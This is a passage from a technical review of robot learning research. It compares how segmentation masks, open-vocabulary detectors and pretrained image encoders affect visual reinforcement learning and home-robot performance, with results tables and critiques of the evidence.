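| Mask R-CNN instead of SAM | 62 | 150 | 37 | 100 | 87 |

In SAM-G, DINOv2 only helps place the points that tell SAM what to segment, yet removing it lowered the average score by 241 points, more than any other removal. Without it, SAM-G loses its whole advantage over PIE-G, which uses no masks and averaged 637 on the same four tasks. Even excellent masks are of little use to the policy if the prompts land on the wrong thing.

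The average of 87 with Mask R-CNN is hardly better than the 71 that DrQ-v2 scored on these tasks without masks. In the sample images, Mask R-CNN only roughly detected the object in the centre. The Mask R-CNN version also trained on poor masks, which may explain part of its low score. However, the same policies averaged 455 with new colours and 481 with mild video, so they had learned something useful. Most of the drop from those scores to 87 probably comes from masks that failed against a busy background.

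The differences among versions of SAM were much smaller. Four versions, including three made for speed, averaged between 701 and 842 on video hard. EfficientSAM had the highest average but ran more slowly than SAM-G's default version. MobileSAM had the lowest average and was about as fast as the default.

The effect of a weaker mask depends on the task. The walker kept most of its score whichever part of the masking method was removed, as long as SAM drew the masks. The score on Cartpole Swingup fell by more than half without DINOv2 or without the fitted weights, probably because the pole is only a few pixels wide. In Ball in Cup, repeated refinement seems to have hurt performance, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it goes wrong when the cup moves into a corner of the image.

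Each figure is an average over three seeds, and some results vary widely between seeds. The complete system scored 112 lower on Ball in Cup than the version without refinement, but its standard deviation there is 101, so the difference could be chance. The drops with Mask R-CNN and in Cartpole without DINOv2 are far too large to be chance.

Masks can also be wrong in a scene that has not changed. In the pen task, the fingers and the pen were hard to separate in 84-by-84-pixel images, and SAM-G's success rate averaged 57% across the altered scenes, compared with 63% for PIE-G. With 160-by-160-pixel images, SAM-G reached 78% and PIE-G 71%. In the unaltered training scene, the larger images raised SAM-G's success rate from 69% to 82%.

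All this segmentation takes time. Even with a fast version of SAM, training SAM-G took longer than training PIE-G.

### Selecting among the segments

SAM-G relies on a person to mark what matters. *Focus-Then-Decide* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has the agent learn it. MobileSAM, a smaller version of SAM, divides each frame into segments without any prompts. A network called an attention selector compares every segment with the whole frame and assigns it a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The policy receives the weighted sum

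o_sel = Σᵢ Aᵢ · oᵢ

where oᵢ is an image containing only segment i and Aᵢ is its weight. Segments with high weights stay bright, and the rest fade almost to nothing.

The selector learns from the task's rewards and from two additional training objectives. In one, a network predicts the reward from the selected image and the action. In the other, a network predicts which action led from one selected image to the next. A car driving past in a background video doesn't help with either prediction, so training encourages the selector to fade it out.

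Chen and colleagues trained their agents with 80 videos in the background and tested them with 20 others. This shift is milder than the one in SAM-G's tests, because the agents had already seen moving backgrounds in training. Focus-Then-Decide scored highest of seven methods in five of eight DMControl tasks. In Walker Walk, it averaged 396, while the next best method averaged 146.

The study also measured how often MobileSAM's segments included the relevant objects. They did in at least 96% of frames in seven tasks, but in only 50% in Cartpole Swingup. The selector put its highest weight on the right objects in 88% of those frames, so the complete system picked them out in 44% of all frames. The system scored 207, below two methods with no segmenter, which scored 289 and 284. Weaker perception also hurt SAM-G more in Cartpole than in any other task.

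The segmenter's and selector's success rates correlated at 0.72 across the eight tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the selector needs a good segmenter to learn. This is plausible, but the correlation comes almost entirely from Cartpole and falls to about 0.14 without that task.

Selection made a large difference in an ablation on Finger Spin, where a robotic finger has to keep an object turning. An agent that received all the segments, without the selector or the additional exercises, earned almost no reward.

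### One token for each object

SAM-G and Focus-Then-Decide both assemble their chosen segments into an image, whereas *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) gives the policy a list of segments. For each task, a person writes a few words, such as "robot", "gripper", "small box" and "target". The open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World draws bounding boxes around whatever matches, and a fast version of SAM turns each bounding box into a mask. The program then averages SAM's features inside each mask to produce one vector, or token, per segment, and the policy adds the bounding box's position to it. The policy doesn't receive the detector's labels, so mislabeling the cube as a gripper does no harm as long as the bounding box is in the right place.

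The policy is a transformer, a type of network that accepts lists of any length and learns how much weight to give each item. It needs that flexibility because the segments change within an episode. In one episode in which a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl, the number of segments ranged from 5 to 21. Parts of the robot's arm merged and split from frame to frame, and objects the task required sometimes disappeared for a while.

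SegDAC could still complete the task despite such gaps. Brown and Berseth attribute this partly to training the policy on the same unsteady segments it later had to use. Team KuzHum's home robot trained only on perfect masks. Brown and Berseth also point out that SAM computes each patch's features using the whole image, so the remaining tokens may contain information about a missing object. Limiting the policy to five tokens worsened its performance in the apple task. Averaging SAM's features over the whole image into a single vector worsened performance in seven of eight tasks, so dividing the image into objects provided a benefit beyond SAM's features alone.

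Brown and Berseth tested SegDAC on eight simulated manipulation tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, colours and textures. They designed the hardest changes to mislead the agents. One covers the cube with pictures of the target, and another makes the table the same blue as the cube. On the blue table, an agent called MaDi, which learns to mask individual pixels, moved its empty gripper to the target as if it already had the cube, while SegDAC pushed the cube into place.

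A later revision of the study added SAM-G to the comparison. SAM-G was the only strong competitor on the hardest changes, but SegDAC's overall score was 88% higher. SegDAC had the advantage of larger images, at 512 by 512 pixels. SAM-G received images of 84 by 84 pixels, a size that had already degraded SAM-G's masks in the pen task.

SAM-G had also learned several of the tasks poorly in the original scene. When the experimenters gave the table a misleading colour, SAM-G lost a smaller share of its score than SegDAC in six of the eight tasks. In the task of picking up a cube, scored from 0 to 1, SAM-G's score fell from about 0.10 to 0.09 and SegDAC's from about 0.34 to 0.11. Part of the 88% therefore reflects SegDAC's better learning in the original scene rather than resistance to change.

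All methods struggled with the hardest camera changes. Even an "easy" change of camera position cut SegDAC's score for pushing a cube by 77%, to 0.10, compared with 0.34 for SAM-G. SegDAC's tokens include positions within the image, which change when the camera moves.

SegDAC trained almost twice as fast as SAM-G and Focus-Then-Decide. It saves tokens instead of images for later learning, so SAM processes each frame only once. Prompting SAM with boxes was also about ten times as fast as having it segment the whole frame without prompts, as Focus-Then-Decide does.

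### Masks as a training target

Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, kept masks out of the policy's input. They started from DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns a world model. The world model compresses each image into a short internal description and predicts how an action will change that description and the reward. The policy then trains on these predictions. A decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the description, so that the description keeps useful information.

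Learning by reconstructing the image works badly with a video in the background, because most of what the decoder has to reconstruct is the video. DreamerV3 failed on all six of the DMControl tasks that Kim and colleagues tried with videos of driving cars. Their system, Segmentation Dreamer, changes only the decoder's target. The encoder still receives the full image, but the decoder has to reconstruct the masked one, so the model doesn't need to encode the cars. With perfect masks from the simulator, Segmentation Dreamer performed about as well on most tasks as DreamerV3 did without video.

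Kim and colleagues compared three ways of using masks from a version of SAM adapted to a single labelled image. The first used the masks as a target, with a correction for wrong masks. The second applied the masks to the input as well. The third used them as a target without the correction. The scores are averages over four seeds.

| Task | Target, with correction | Input and target | Target, no correction |
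|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 730 | 565 | 719 |
| Cartpole Swingup, sparse rewards | 521 | 457 | 408 |
| Cheetah Run | 619 | 524 | 486 |
| Hopper Stand | 846 | 689 | 790 |
| Reacher Easy | 597 | 642 | 415 |
| Walker Run | 730 | 589 | 557 |
| Average | 674 | 578 | 563 |

### Why a wrong mask does less damage as a target

If a mask on the input leaves out the walker's leg, the policy has to act without seeing the leg. The same mistake in a training target is one bad example among many for the decoder, so the model can still learn to represent the leg if most masks include it. The model's memory of earlier frames also helps compensate for masks that flicker. Segmentation Dreamer needs no masks after training, so a segmentation failure during use can't affect it.

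That is only part of the explanation, however, because masks as an uncorrected target averaged slightly less than masks as input. SAM often missed parts of the robot, and the uncorrected model learned to leave them out too. The correction uses a second decoder, which predicts the mask itself from the world model's description. Where this decoder marks a pixel as relevant and SAM does not, training ignores the reconstruction error at that pixel:

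ignored pixels = (relevant according to the world model) \ (relevant according to SAM)

The backslash means "but not". The second decoder is less likely to copy SAM's brief omissions, so a disagreement of this kind usually means that SAM missed something. In a Cheetah Run experiment, the correction recovered much of what SAM had left out and added only a moderate amount of background. It does not remove background that SAM wrongly includes.

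The standard errors are large, up to 151 points in the sparse-reward task, and Reacher Easy showed the opposite result. Kim and colleagues also plotted each episode's score against SAM's mask accuracy in that episode. As the masks got worse, scores fell faster for the policy that received masked images.

Poor behaviour by the policy also made the masks worse. In the sparse-reward version of Cartpole, the weaker policy often left the pole at the edge of the track, where it was partly hidden and SAM had trouble segmenting it.

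A drawback of using masks only in training is that the encoder itself has to learn to ignore backgrounds, which it can do only if the training backgrounds vary. Kim and colleagues trained on 100 videos and tested on other videos of the same kind. They did not try the harder shift used to test SAM-G, from one still scene to a video, so their average of 674 is not comparable with SAM-G's 770.

Masks are also easier to obtain when they can be prepared in advance. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses such masks to guide models that infer actions from video. The robot always starts in the same place, so one box on the first frame is enough for SAM 2.1 to track it through the rest of the recording, even with moving backgrounds and a shaking camera.

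Masked input can work better than it did for Kim and colleagues if the mask model is trained for the conditions in which it will be used. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used SAM 3.1 offline to label clean images from the simulator, then trained a small network to repair damaged images and predict the masks. On clean images, masking did not lower DreamerV3's average score, which was 769 with masked input and 767 with the full scene. When rain, blur, noise and other damage alternated during an episode, DreamerV3 scored 562 without the network and 730 with it. The network had been trained on the same seven kinds of damage. On six unfamiliar kinds, scores with the network were between 70% and 97% of the clean score.

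Neither design protects against a person choosing the wrong objects. In Cheetah Run, Kim and colleagues first marked only the cheetah's body as relevant. Even with perfect masks, the agent did worse than DreamerV3 did without distractions, because the model wasn't trained to represent the ground the cheetah pushes against. Adding the ground to the masks sped up learning and closed most of the gap. Such omissions are harder to fix when nobody can list the relevant objects in advance, as with the obstacles a self-driving car might meet.

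## A home robot with true and with predicted object labels

Most of the simulated robots that used SAM's masks had everything they needed in view. A home robot must first find its object, often in another room, so a wrong label can send it to the wrong place before it touches anything. In *HomeRobot*, Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for such robots and tested the same trained skills both with the simulator's correct object labels and with labels from a pretrained detector.

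### Fetching a named object

Each task has the form "Move the cup from the couch to the table." The robot starts in an unfamiliar home, without a map. The instruction specifies what kind of furniture the object is on, but not where that furniture is. The benchmark has 60 simulated homes and 2,535 objects in 129 categories. None of the test objects appears in training, and some belong to new categories. All 21 kinds of furniture appear in training.

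The robot has to find the object, pick it up, find the goal furniture and place the object there, all within 1,250 steps. The simulator doesn't model grasping. If the object is in view and the gripper comes within 80 centimetres, the object jumps into the gripper.

Yenamandra and colleagues wrote a rule-based controller and trained a set of RL skills, and either could handle navigation or manipulation. The learned skills receive depth images, joint angles and segmentation masks but no colour image, so they depend on the masks to tell a cup from a bowl. In training, the simulator supplied the masks. For the second test, the open-vocabulary detector Detic produced them from the colour image. The skills stayed the same, so the difference in success measures almost directly how much perception errors hurt performance.

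### Replacing the true labels

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the robot got through each stage, first with true labels and then with Detic's.

| Navigation | Manipulation | Found object | Picked it up | Found goal furniture | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 66.6 → 21.7 | 61.1 → 10.2 | 50.9 → 6.2 | 14.8 → 0.4 |
| Learned | Rule-based | 65.4 → 21.9 | 54.8 → 11.5 | 43.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 0.6 |
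| Rule-based | Learned | 56.5 → 29.4 | 51.5 → 13.2 | 42.3 → 5.8 | 13.2 → 0.5 |
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 54.1 → 28.7 | 48.5 → 15.2 | 31.5 → 5.3 | 5.1 → 0.4 |

When all the robot's skills were learned, using Detic's labels instead of true ones cut its success rate by a factor of 37, from 14.8% to 0.4%. Performance fell at every stage. Once the robot had found the object, it picked it up 92% of the time with true labels and 47% with Detic's. It then found the goal furniture 83% of the time with true labels and 61% with Detic's, and placed the object successfully 29% and 6% of the time, respectively. Finding the furniture showed the smallest drop, probably because furniture is large.

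Even with true labels, the robot failed 85% of tasks, so a perfect detector would not have made it useful. Placing was the weakest skill. In *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report*, Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey (2024) examined 32 failed placements by the original learned robot. The object was unstable in eight, the robot missed the furniture in seven, and its arm blocked the camera in five. Only three involved a wrong detection of the furniture. In another five, the simulator's labels omitted the furniture, so even the "true" labels contain errors.

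Detic made the robot less dependent on familiar objects. With all skills learned, the robot found 21.5% of objects from familiar categories and 20.7% from new ones. The skills had not been trained on the new categories, but Detic could detect them by name.

### A map that keeps old detections

Performance fell less with rule-based navigation than with learned navigation when Detic supplied the labels. Yenamandra and colleagues attribute this to the map that the rule-based program builds. The program combines Detic's masks with the depth image to locate each detected object, then marks it on a floor plan divided into 5-centimetre squares. If a square contains both the named object and the right starting furniture, the robot heads for it. Otherwise it visits furniture of the right kind that it hasn't yet been near, or explores the nearest unknown area.

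One detection can mark a square, so the robot can keep heading for a cup that Detic misses in later frames. The learned skills also have a memory, a recurrent network, but Kuzma and colleagues warn that it may lose track of objects seen earlier. With Detic, the learned search took an average of 539 steps in the runs where it ended, compared with 302 with true labels. The rule-based search took 335 steps with Detic and 292 with true labels.

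The map is a plausible explanation, but no experiment tested rule-based search without it. Rule-based search's advantage over learned search with Detic's labels is also uncertain. In a breakdown by object category, rule-based search found 22.2% of familiar and 21.1% of new kinds of object, hardly more than learned search. Both figures are well below the overall 28.7%, so the three can't all describe the same set of tasks. Rule-based search still shows the smaller fall in the breakdown, because it started from a lower score.

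A map also preserves false detections. If Detic once labels a stool as a table, the robot may later carry the object there.

### Skills trained only on perfect labels

The robot does worse with predicted labels partly because its learned skill was trained on perfect ones. Before the robot picks up an object, this skill moves it closer and centres the object in its camera image. This took 26 steps on average with true labels and 101 with Detic's predicted labels. Detic often failed to detect the object consistently, even from viewpoints chosen to show it, and the skill's training had not included masks that disappear.

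To prepare the navigation skills for missed detections, Yenamandra and colleagues removed each object from the masks with 50% probability during training. This exposed the skills to missing objects but not to mislabeled ones, such as a chair labeled "table". They did not train skills on Detic's own output, whereas Brown and Berseth later trained SegDAC on its own unsteady segments. The drop from 14.8% to 0.4% therefore reflects both Detic's errors and the skills' lack of training on them.

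Kuzma and colleagues give different success rates for the same swap, 11.6% with true labels and 0.8% with predicted labels. No combination in the current version of the HomeRobot paper has these values. They almost certainly come from an earlier version, which tested the first release of the trained skills. Kuzma and colleagues mostly used that release, but when they tried the second, success with true labels rose by just over three percentage points, the difference between 11.6% and 14.8%.

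The two versions suggest that better training on perfect labels did little for a robot that had to use Detic. With true labels, the newer skills found the object in 66.6% of tasks, up from 55.7%. With Detic's labels, that rate rose only from 19.8% to 21.7%, and the rate of completed tasks did not improve.

### Twenty trials in a real apartment

Yenamandra and colleagues also tested both controllers in a real three-room apartment, on a wheeled robot with one arm that costs about $25,000. Detic supplied the object labels. In 20 trials each, the rule-based controller completed three tasks (15%) and the learned one four (20%). Each found the object in 14 trials. The learned controller picked it up nine times and the rule-based one seven, apparently because the learned controller lined the robot up better as it approached the object. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals run from about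 5% to 36% for the rule-based controller and 8% to 42% for the learned one, so neither is clearly better.

Both rates are far above the 0.4% in simulation, but the real test was easier in some ways. The apartment was smaller, and the robot counted as having found an object once the object was in view and within a metre. In simulation, the robot had to come within 10 centimetres of a set viewpoint. But the real robot had to grasp objects physically. Detic's misclassifications caused many failures in both settings.

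### Repairs from the 2023 challenge

A 2023 competition invited other researchers to improve on these controllers using only predicted labels. Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* that only seven of the 61 teams beat the original controllers. On 250 hidden tasks, the original rule-based controller completed 0.8% and the learned one completed none. UniTeam won with 10.8%, followed by Rulai with 3.2% and KuzHum (Kuzma and colleagues) with 2.4%.

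UniTeam kept Detic and the rule-based approach but changed how the robot used the detections:

- **Thresholds:** The robot accepted less confident detections of small objects, which it had often overlooked, and demanded more confidence for goal furniture, which Detic often mislabelled.
- **Height:** It ignored detections at floor level, because Detic sometimes labelled the floor as a table.
- **Choice of furniture:** It went to the reachable piece with the highest confidence instead of the nearest one.
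- **Retries:** After each attempt to pick something up, it checked whether it was holding the object. If not, it looked to the left and right, and if that failed, it resumed the search.

UniTeam also improved navigation and placing, and the report doesn't test the changes separately, so we don't know how much of the gain came from better use of detections. In most of the remaining failures, the robot missed the object or furniture or mistook something else for it. Detic sometimes assigned very high confidence to the wrong furniture, and a threshold high enough to remove these errors would also remove correct detections.

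To improve detection, Kuzma and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 detector on 50,000 images from the simulated homes and used MobileSAM to turn its boxes into masks. On its own, this detector raised the rate of finding objects only from 19.8% to 22.8%, and the robot completed no tasks. When they combined it with Detic, the robot found the object in 38.4% of tasks and completed 4.0%, up from 0.8% with Detic alone. YOLOv8 was good at detecting furniture and familiar small objects, while Detic could find objects from other categories. Retraining the placing skill raised the completion rate to 5.2%. The robot also repeated the search until it held the object, which may account for some of the gain.

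The evidence for tracking is weaker. Kuzma and colleagues list a tracker as future work, to stop masks from vanishing between frames. Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues report that the team's competition entry did use YOLOv8's tracking feature. But neither report compares the robot with and without it, so the competition doesn't show how much tracking helped.

Rulai also retrained its detector on a mix of simulated and real images. The team found that detectors trained on ordinary photographs produced many false positives in the simulator, partly because the simulated images were not realistic enough. This may be another reason the original robots did better in the real apartment.

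The top three teams each got three trials on the real robot. UniTeam succeeded once, and the other two teams failed all three trials. The original learned robot, which had completed none of the 250 simulated tasks, succeeded twice. Three trials are too few to rank the systems.

### Mapping the home before the task

HomeRobot's robots built their maps while searching. In *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024), a person first films the home with an iPhone that records depth, which takes less than a minute per room. A detector called OWL-ViT searches every frame for a long list of household objects. SAM turns its boxes into masks, and each detected object receives a CLIP vector. The program then divides the room into 5-centimetre cubes and stores one vector in each:

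v = Σᵢ cᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

Here eᵢ is the CLIP vector of the i-th detection that covers the cube, and cᵢ is the detector's confidence in it. When someone asks for an object, the robot drives to the cube whose vector best matches the request. If OWL-ViT misses a cup in one frame, it can still find the cup in others. The map doesn't change after the scan. The robot can cope if the cup moves slightly, but not if someone takes it to another room.

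Once the robot arrives, it takes a new image. A pretrained model called AnyGrasp generates possible grasps for everything in view, and a version of SAM that accepts text keeps only the grasps on the named object. None of these models needed training on the robot or in the home.

In ten real homes, OK-Robot completed 58.5% of 171 attempts to pick up an object and drop it somewhere else. The rate was 82.4% after the experimenters tidied the rooms, reworded some requests and excluded objects that were too large, translucent or slippery. These changes affect both detection and grasping, so the 24-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of either.

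Liu and colleagues broke the failures down into navigation, grasping and dropping, and found many different causes within each. OK-Robot may retrieve the wrong place from the map when a request is awkwardly worded, be unable to reach the right place, or lose its grip on an object. It doesn't check whether a step has worked, so it can't recover from any of these errors.

Liu and colleagues describe the result as nearly 1.8 times the performance of prior work. That prior work appears to be the winner of the 2023 competition, which succeeded in one of three trials (33%). OK-Robot also had the advantage of a scan made in advance.

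### Modular home robots in 2025 and 2026

Later systems built from separate modules added the checks that OK-Robot lacks. *BINDER* (2025) monitors video continuously so the robot can notice changes between the occasional updates of its 3D map. *ANCHOR* (2026) adjusts the position of the robot's base, because a robot can reach the right place but stop where its arm can't do the task. It also tries to recover when something goes wrong. In 60 trials on a real robot, ANCHOR completed 71.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% for the baseline. It recovered from 71.4% of the problems it detected. Its remaining failures came mainly from confusing objects with similar textures in cluttered scenes and from wrong depth readings, especially on reflective surfaces.

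Grasping causes more failures than detection in some recent systems. *UniManip* (2026) reports 60% success on its hardest tasks, with failed grasps in 16% of trials. For the tabletop system TiPToP, Shen and colleagues traced the causes of 55 failures in 173 trials. Grasping accounted for 31, inexact object shapes for 13, detection for 6 and planning for 5. Detection errors caused only about 3% of trials to fail, though TiPToP doesn't have to search a home. HomeRobot's simulated results can't show whether grasping would have caused more failures than detection, because the simulator did the grasping.

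In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined why their robot failed at longer simulated household tasks. The robot used a VLA that succeeded at 80% of single skills, but the robot completed only 19 of 100 tasks that each required 2 to 15 skills. For each failure, they identified the first error from which the robot did not recover. Manipulation caused 43 of the 81 failures, navigation and the robot's stopping position caused 21, and planning caused 17.

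They then used pretrained vision models to check the robot's position without retraining the VLA. The open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO finds the target, SAM outlines it, and a depth image gives its distance. If the target is too far away, the robot moves closer before the VLA starts to manipulate it. The same models help correct the gripper's position. Together with a visual memory and instructions drawn from demonstration videos, these checks raised success from 19% to 47%. On a real robot, successes rose from 5 to 13 out of 20 trials. However, the position check depends on correct detection, so if Grounding DINO marks the wrong can, the robot will move into position to grasp that can.

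### A confident box around the wrong object

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested how often detectors make this mistake when something hides the target. The target was a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce on a simulated table, with a wall of other food items between it and the camera. The simulator counted the target's visible pixels, and the study classed the target as visible if there were at least 40.

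| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Scenes in which Grounding DINO reported it | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| Average confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Grounding DINO's confidence hardly changed as other items hid the target, because the detector marked similar items instead. With 12 items in the way, none of its confident boxes matched the target. Even when the target was fully visible, only 29% matched, because the box often enclosed the whole group.

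Two other models, OWLv2 and SAM3, marked the right object every time it was fully visible, and their confidence fell as it became hidden. But the drop in confidence was little help in choosing a threshold. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the views with a visible target, OWLv2 also reported the target in 95% of the most crowded scenes, and none of those detections was on the target.

The problem also appeared in real video. In 138 frames where less than 30% of an object's usual area was visible, Grounding DINO reported the object in 99%, and 94% of those boxes missed it. He's explanation is that the box moves to another object of the same kind. That fits the 39 frames from clips that contained a second such object, but the other 99 frames came from clips with only one, and the box matched it in only 8% of them. Part of this may be due to the scoring, which compares the box with the visible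 part of the object, so a box around the whole object could count as a miss.

Some of these errors would not count as failures in HomeRobot, where any cup on the right kind of furniture is acceptable. They matter when someone wants a particular cup. He and Xu, whose survey shares an author with this study, cite the study as a reason to check that a detector has found the intended object and not just one of the right category.

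Maps and tracking offer limited protection against detection errors. OK-Robot's map gives more weight to confident detections, even when they are wrong. He also tested whether a robot could catch the error by remembering where it had last detected the target. With Grounding DINO, comparing the new box with the remembered position was no better than guessing, even when that position was exact. The items hiding the target were in almost the same place in the image, so a box around one of them looked plausible.

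Moving the camera helped more. In 40 scenes with a hidden soup can, the robot could locate the can in 5% of scenes from its starting view and in all of them after combining three better views. The estimated position was within 10 centimetres of the true one in 58% of scenes, but within 8 centimetres in only 22%. He did not test whether a robot could grasp the can using these estimates. A robot that moves its camera only when Grounding DINO's confidence is low would rarely get the better views, because in the most crowded scenes the detector's confidence passed the threshold 92% of the time.

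## Frozen image features against training from scratch

The home robots depended on a detector that named objects, but many other policies receive only features from an image encoder. That encoder can be pretrained, or it can be trained from scratch, starting with random weights and learning from the same demonstrations or rewards as the rest of the policy. Since 2022, researchers have compared the two approaches many times and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested under different conditions.

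### Policies trained on a few demonstrations

Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, froze existing computer vision encoders, trained mostly on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, and used imitation learning to train policies on the encoders' features. They tested the policies in four simulated settings: finding a location in a scanned home, DMControl's movement tasks, handling objects with a robotic hand, and opening doors and turning knobs in a kitchen. The last three had few demonstrations, with 100 per task for DMControl and the hand and only 25 in the kitchen.

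Every pretrained encoder led to better policies than training from scratch in all four settings. MoCo, which learns without labels to recognize differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph, was the best on average. In the homes, a policy using MoCo did as well as one that received its own position and the target's directly from the simulator. In the other settings, policies with ground-truth perception still did better.

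Parisi and colleagues closed that gap by taking features from different layers of the encoder. Early layers keep edges and positions, while the last ones mostly record what kinds of objects are in the image. Late layers worked better for navigating a home, and earlier ones for precise movements. A combination of three layers, from a version of MoCo trained only with cropping, was competitive with ground-truth perception in all four settings and beat it in the kitchen. Image features can outperform the simulator's numbers because those numbers, though complete, are not necessarily in a form that is easy to learn from.

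Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained an encoder specifically for robots, using 3,500 hours of video of people cooking, assembling things and doing other everyday activities. One part of the training compares three frames i, j and k from a clip, in that order, with a frame from another video:

L = −log [ e^S(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (e^S(zᵢ, zⱼ) + e^S(zᵢ, zₖ) + e^S(zᵢ, z′)) ]

Here z is a frame's feature vector, z′ is a feature vector from the other video, and S is the negative distance between two vectors. The loss is small when frame i is closer to frame j than to the later frame or the unrelated one, so the features must capture how a scene changes over time. Training also links these changes to written descriptions of the video and uses a penalty to keep the features compact.

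Nair and colleagues froze R3M and tested it on 12 simulated tasks with 5 to 100 demonstrations each. R3M raised success by more than 20% over training from scratch and more than 10% over CLIP and MoCo. With R3M, a real robot arm learned tasks such as folding a towel, using 20 demonstrations per task. It succeeded more than half the time on average, nearly twice as often as with CLIP.

### Reinforcement learning and altered scenes

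Those comparisons tested policies in scenes much like the ones they were trained in. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced PIE-G, used RL to train a policy on top of a frozen ImageNet encoder, then tested it in changed scenes. In the hardest test, the strongest competing method was SVEA, which trains its encoder from scratch on heavily altered copies of the task's images. PIE-G's policy was also trained on heavily altered images, so SVEA is a fairer comparison than the plain DrQ-v2 agent.

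When a video replaced the whole background, PIE-G beat SVEA in all six tasks. The reported gains averaged 55%, ranging from 2% in Cartpole Swingup to 127% in Finger Spin. With milder video backgrounds, PIE-G had the best score in only two of the six tasks. The pretrained encoder therefore helped most when the test images differed most from the training images.

In a drawer-opening task, PIE-G succeeded 97% of the time with the original texture and 79% to 97% with three new ones. DrQ-v2 succeeded every time with the original texture but between 2% and 53% of the time with the new ones.

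PIE-G's performance also depended on which encoder layer supplied the features. In Walker Walk, it scored 884 with features from the second of four layers and 306 with features from the last, consistent with Parisi and colleagues' finding about precise movements. The encoder's weights were frozen, but it kept recalculating the average and spread of its features, including on the test images. This improved performance in altered scenes.

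### Which images to pretrain on

There is mixed evidence that videos of people using their hands, which show manipulation directly, make better training material for robots than photographs of dogs and cars. In the PIE-G study, replacing ImageNet with the video collection that R3M uses lowered the score in Walker Walk with a video background from 600 to 441, though the training method was not R3M's. Parisi and colleagues found that even images from the simulators themselves were no better for pretraining than photographs, and were worse for the movement and manipulation tasks. But the team had far fewer simulator images of those tasks, about 305,000 in total.

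Dasari and colleagues compared pretraining datasets in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (2023). Jones, Zhou and Pattinson summarize the study in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), writing that imitation policies worked well with new objects and positions when their encoders were pretrained on standard image datasets such as ImageNet. A policy trained from scratch averaged 0% over the three tasks.

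In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (2023), Majumdar and colleagues looked for one encoder that would suit every task. They assembled CortexBench, a collection of 17 tasks that includes movement, manipulation and navigation, and trained an encoder called VC-1 on first-person video and ordinary photographs. No encoder, including VC-1, was best on every task. But when they adapted VC-1 to each kind of task, either by training it further on the task itself or by continuing its pretraining on images from that setting, it matched or beat the best earlier results on all of CortexBench's benchmarks. This was a demanding comparison because those results came from unrelated, specialized methods. The improvement from adapting VC-1 also suggested that freezing the encoder had limited its performance.

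### A stronger from-scratch baseline

A pretrained encoder can look good because it is compared with a weak baseline. In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier experiments, changing the from-scratch policies only by randomly shifting each image a small amount during training. This technique was already widely used in RL but uncommon in imitation learning. Rajeswaran co-authored this paper as well as the Parisi study and R3M, and Parisi's team supplied the original demonstrations.

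The table shows the imitation learning results. The last column gives the best score on each task among three frozen encoders: R3M, MVP (another encoder trained on images of people handling objects) and the multi-layer MoCo encoder of Parisi and colleagues. Scores for the hand and the real robot are success rates, and the rest are DMControl scores out of 1,000.

| Task | From scratch | From scratch, shifted images | Best frozen encoder |
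|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: turn a pen | 22% | 75% | 81% |
| Hand: move a ball | 17% | 51% | 48% |
| Finger Spin | 648 | 661 | 699 |
| Reacher Easy | 261 | 657 | 615 |
| Cheetah Run | 470 | 449 | 558 |
| Walker Stand | 699 | 876 | 818 |
| Walker Walk | 699 | 792 | 788 |
| Real robot: reach | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Real robot: pick up | 25% | 55% | 35% |

Training from scratch lost to the best frozen encoder for each task on all nine tasks, but it won on five once the training images were shifted. For turning a pen, shifting the images closed 53 points of the 59-point gap between the two approaches without extra demonstrations. Much of the advantage that earlier studies credited to pretraining therefore came from comparing it with a policy that overfitted a small set of images.

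Several of the remaining differences are within the margin of error, so the table supports a tie better than an advantage for either approach. Hansen and colleagues reached a similar result with two RL algorithms. In one of them, DrQ-v2, they removed the shifts when they added a frozen encoder, which may have put the pretrained features at a disadvantage. They concluded that the main benefit of frozen encoders at the time was that they required less computation.

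They also suggested two reasons why pretraining did not help more. First, the encoders had learned from real photographs and video, while most of the tasks were simulated. Further training on the task's own images reduced this mismatch. Second, the standard tasks never required a policy to work in scenes that looked different from those it was trained on, where they expected pretrained features to matter most.

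### Rankings that change with the learning method

In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether one frozen encoder can be better than another regardless of how the policy learns. They tested 14 encoders on 21 simulated manipulation tasks with three learning methods. They did not include a policy trained from scratch, so their results concern only the choice among pretrained encoders.

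The encoder rankings were unstable with RL. CLIP did extremely well in one simulator and worst in another. When Hu and colleagues repeated the first experiment with six new seeds, R3M's success rate changed by about 25 percentage points, so an RL study with only a few seeds could easily pick the wrong encoder.

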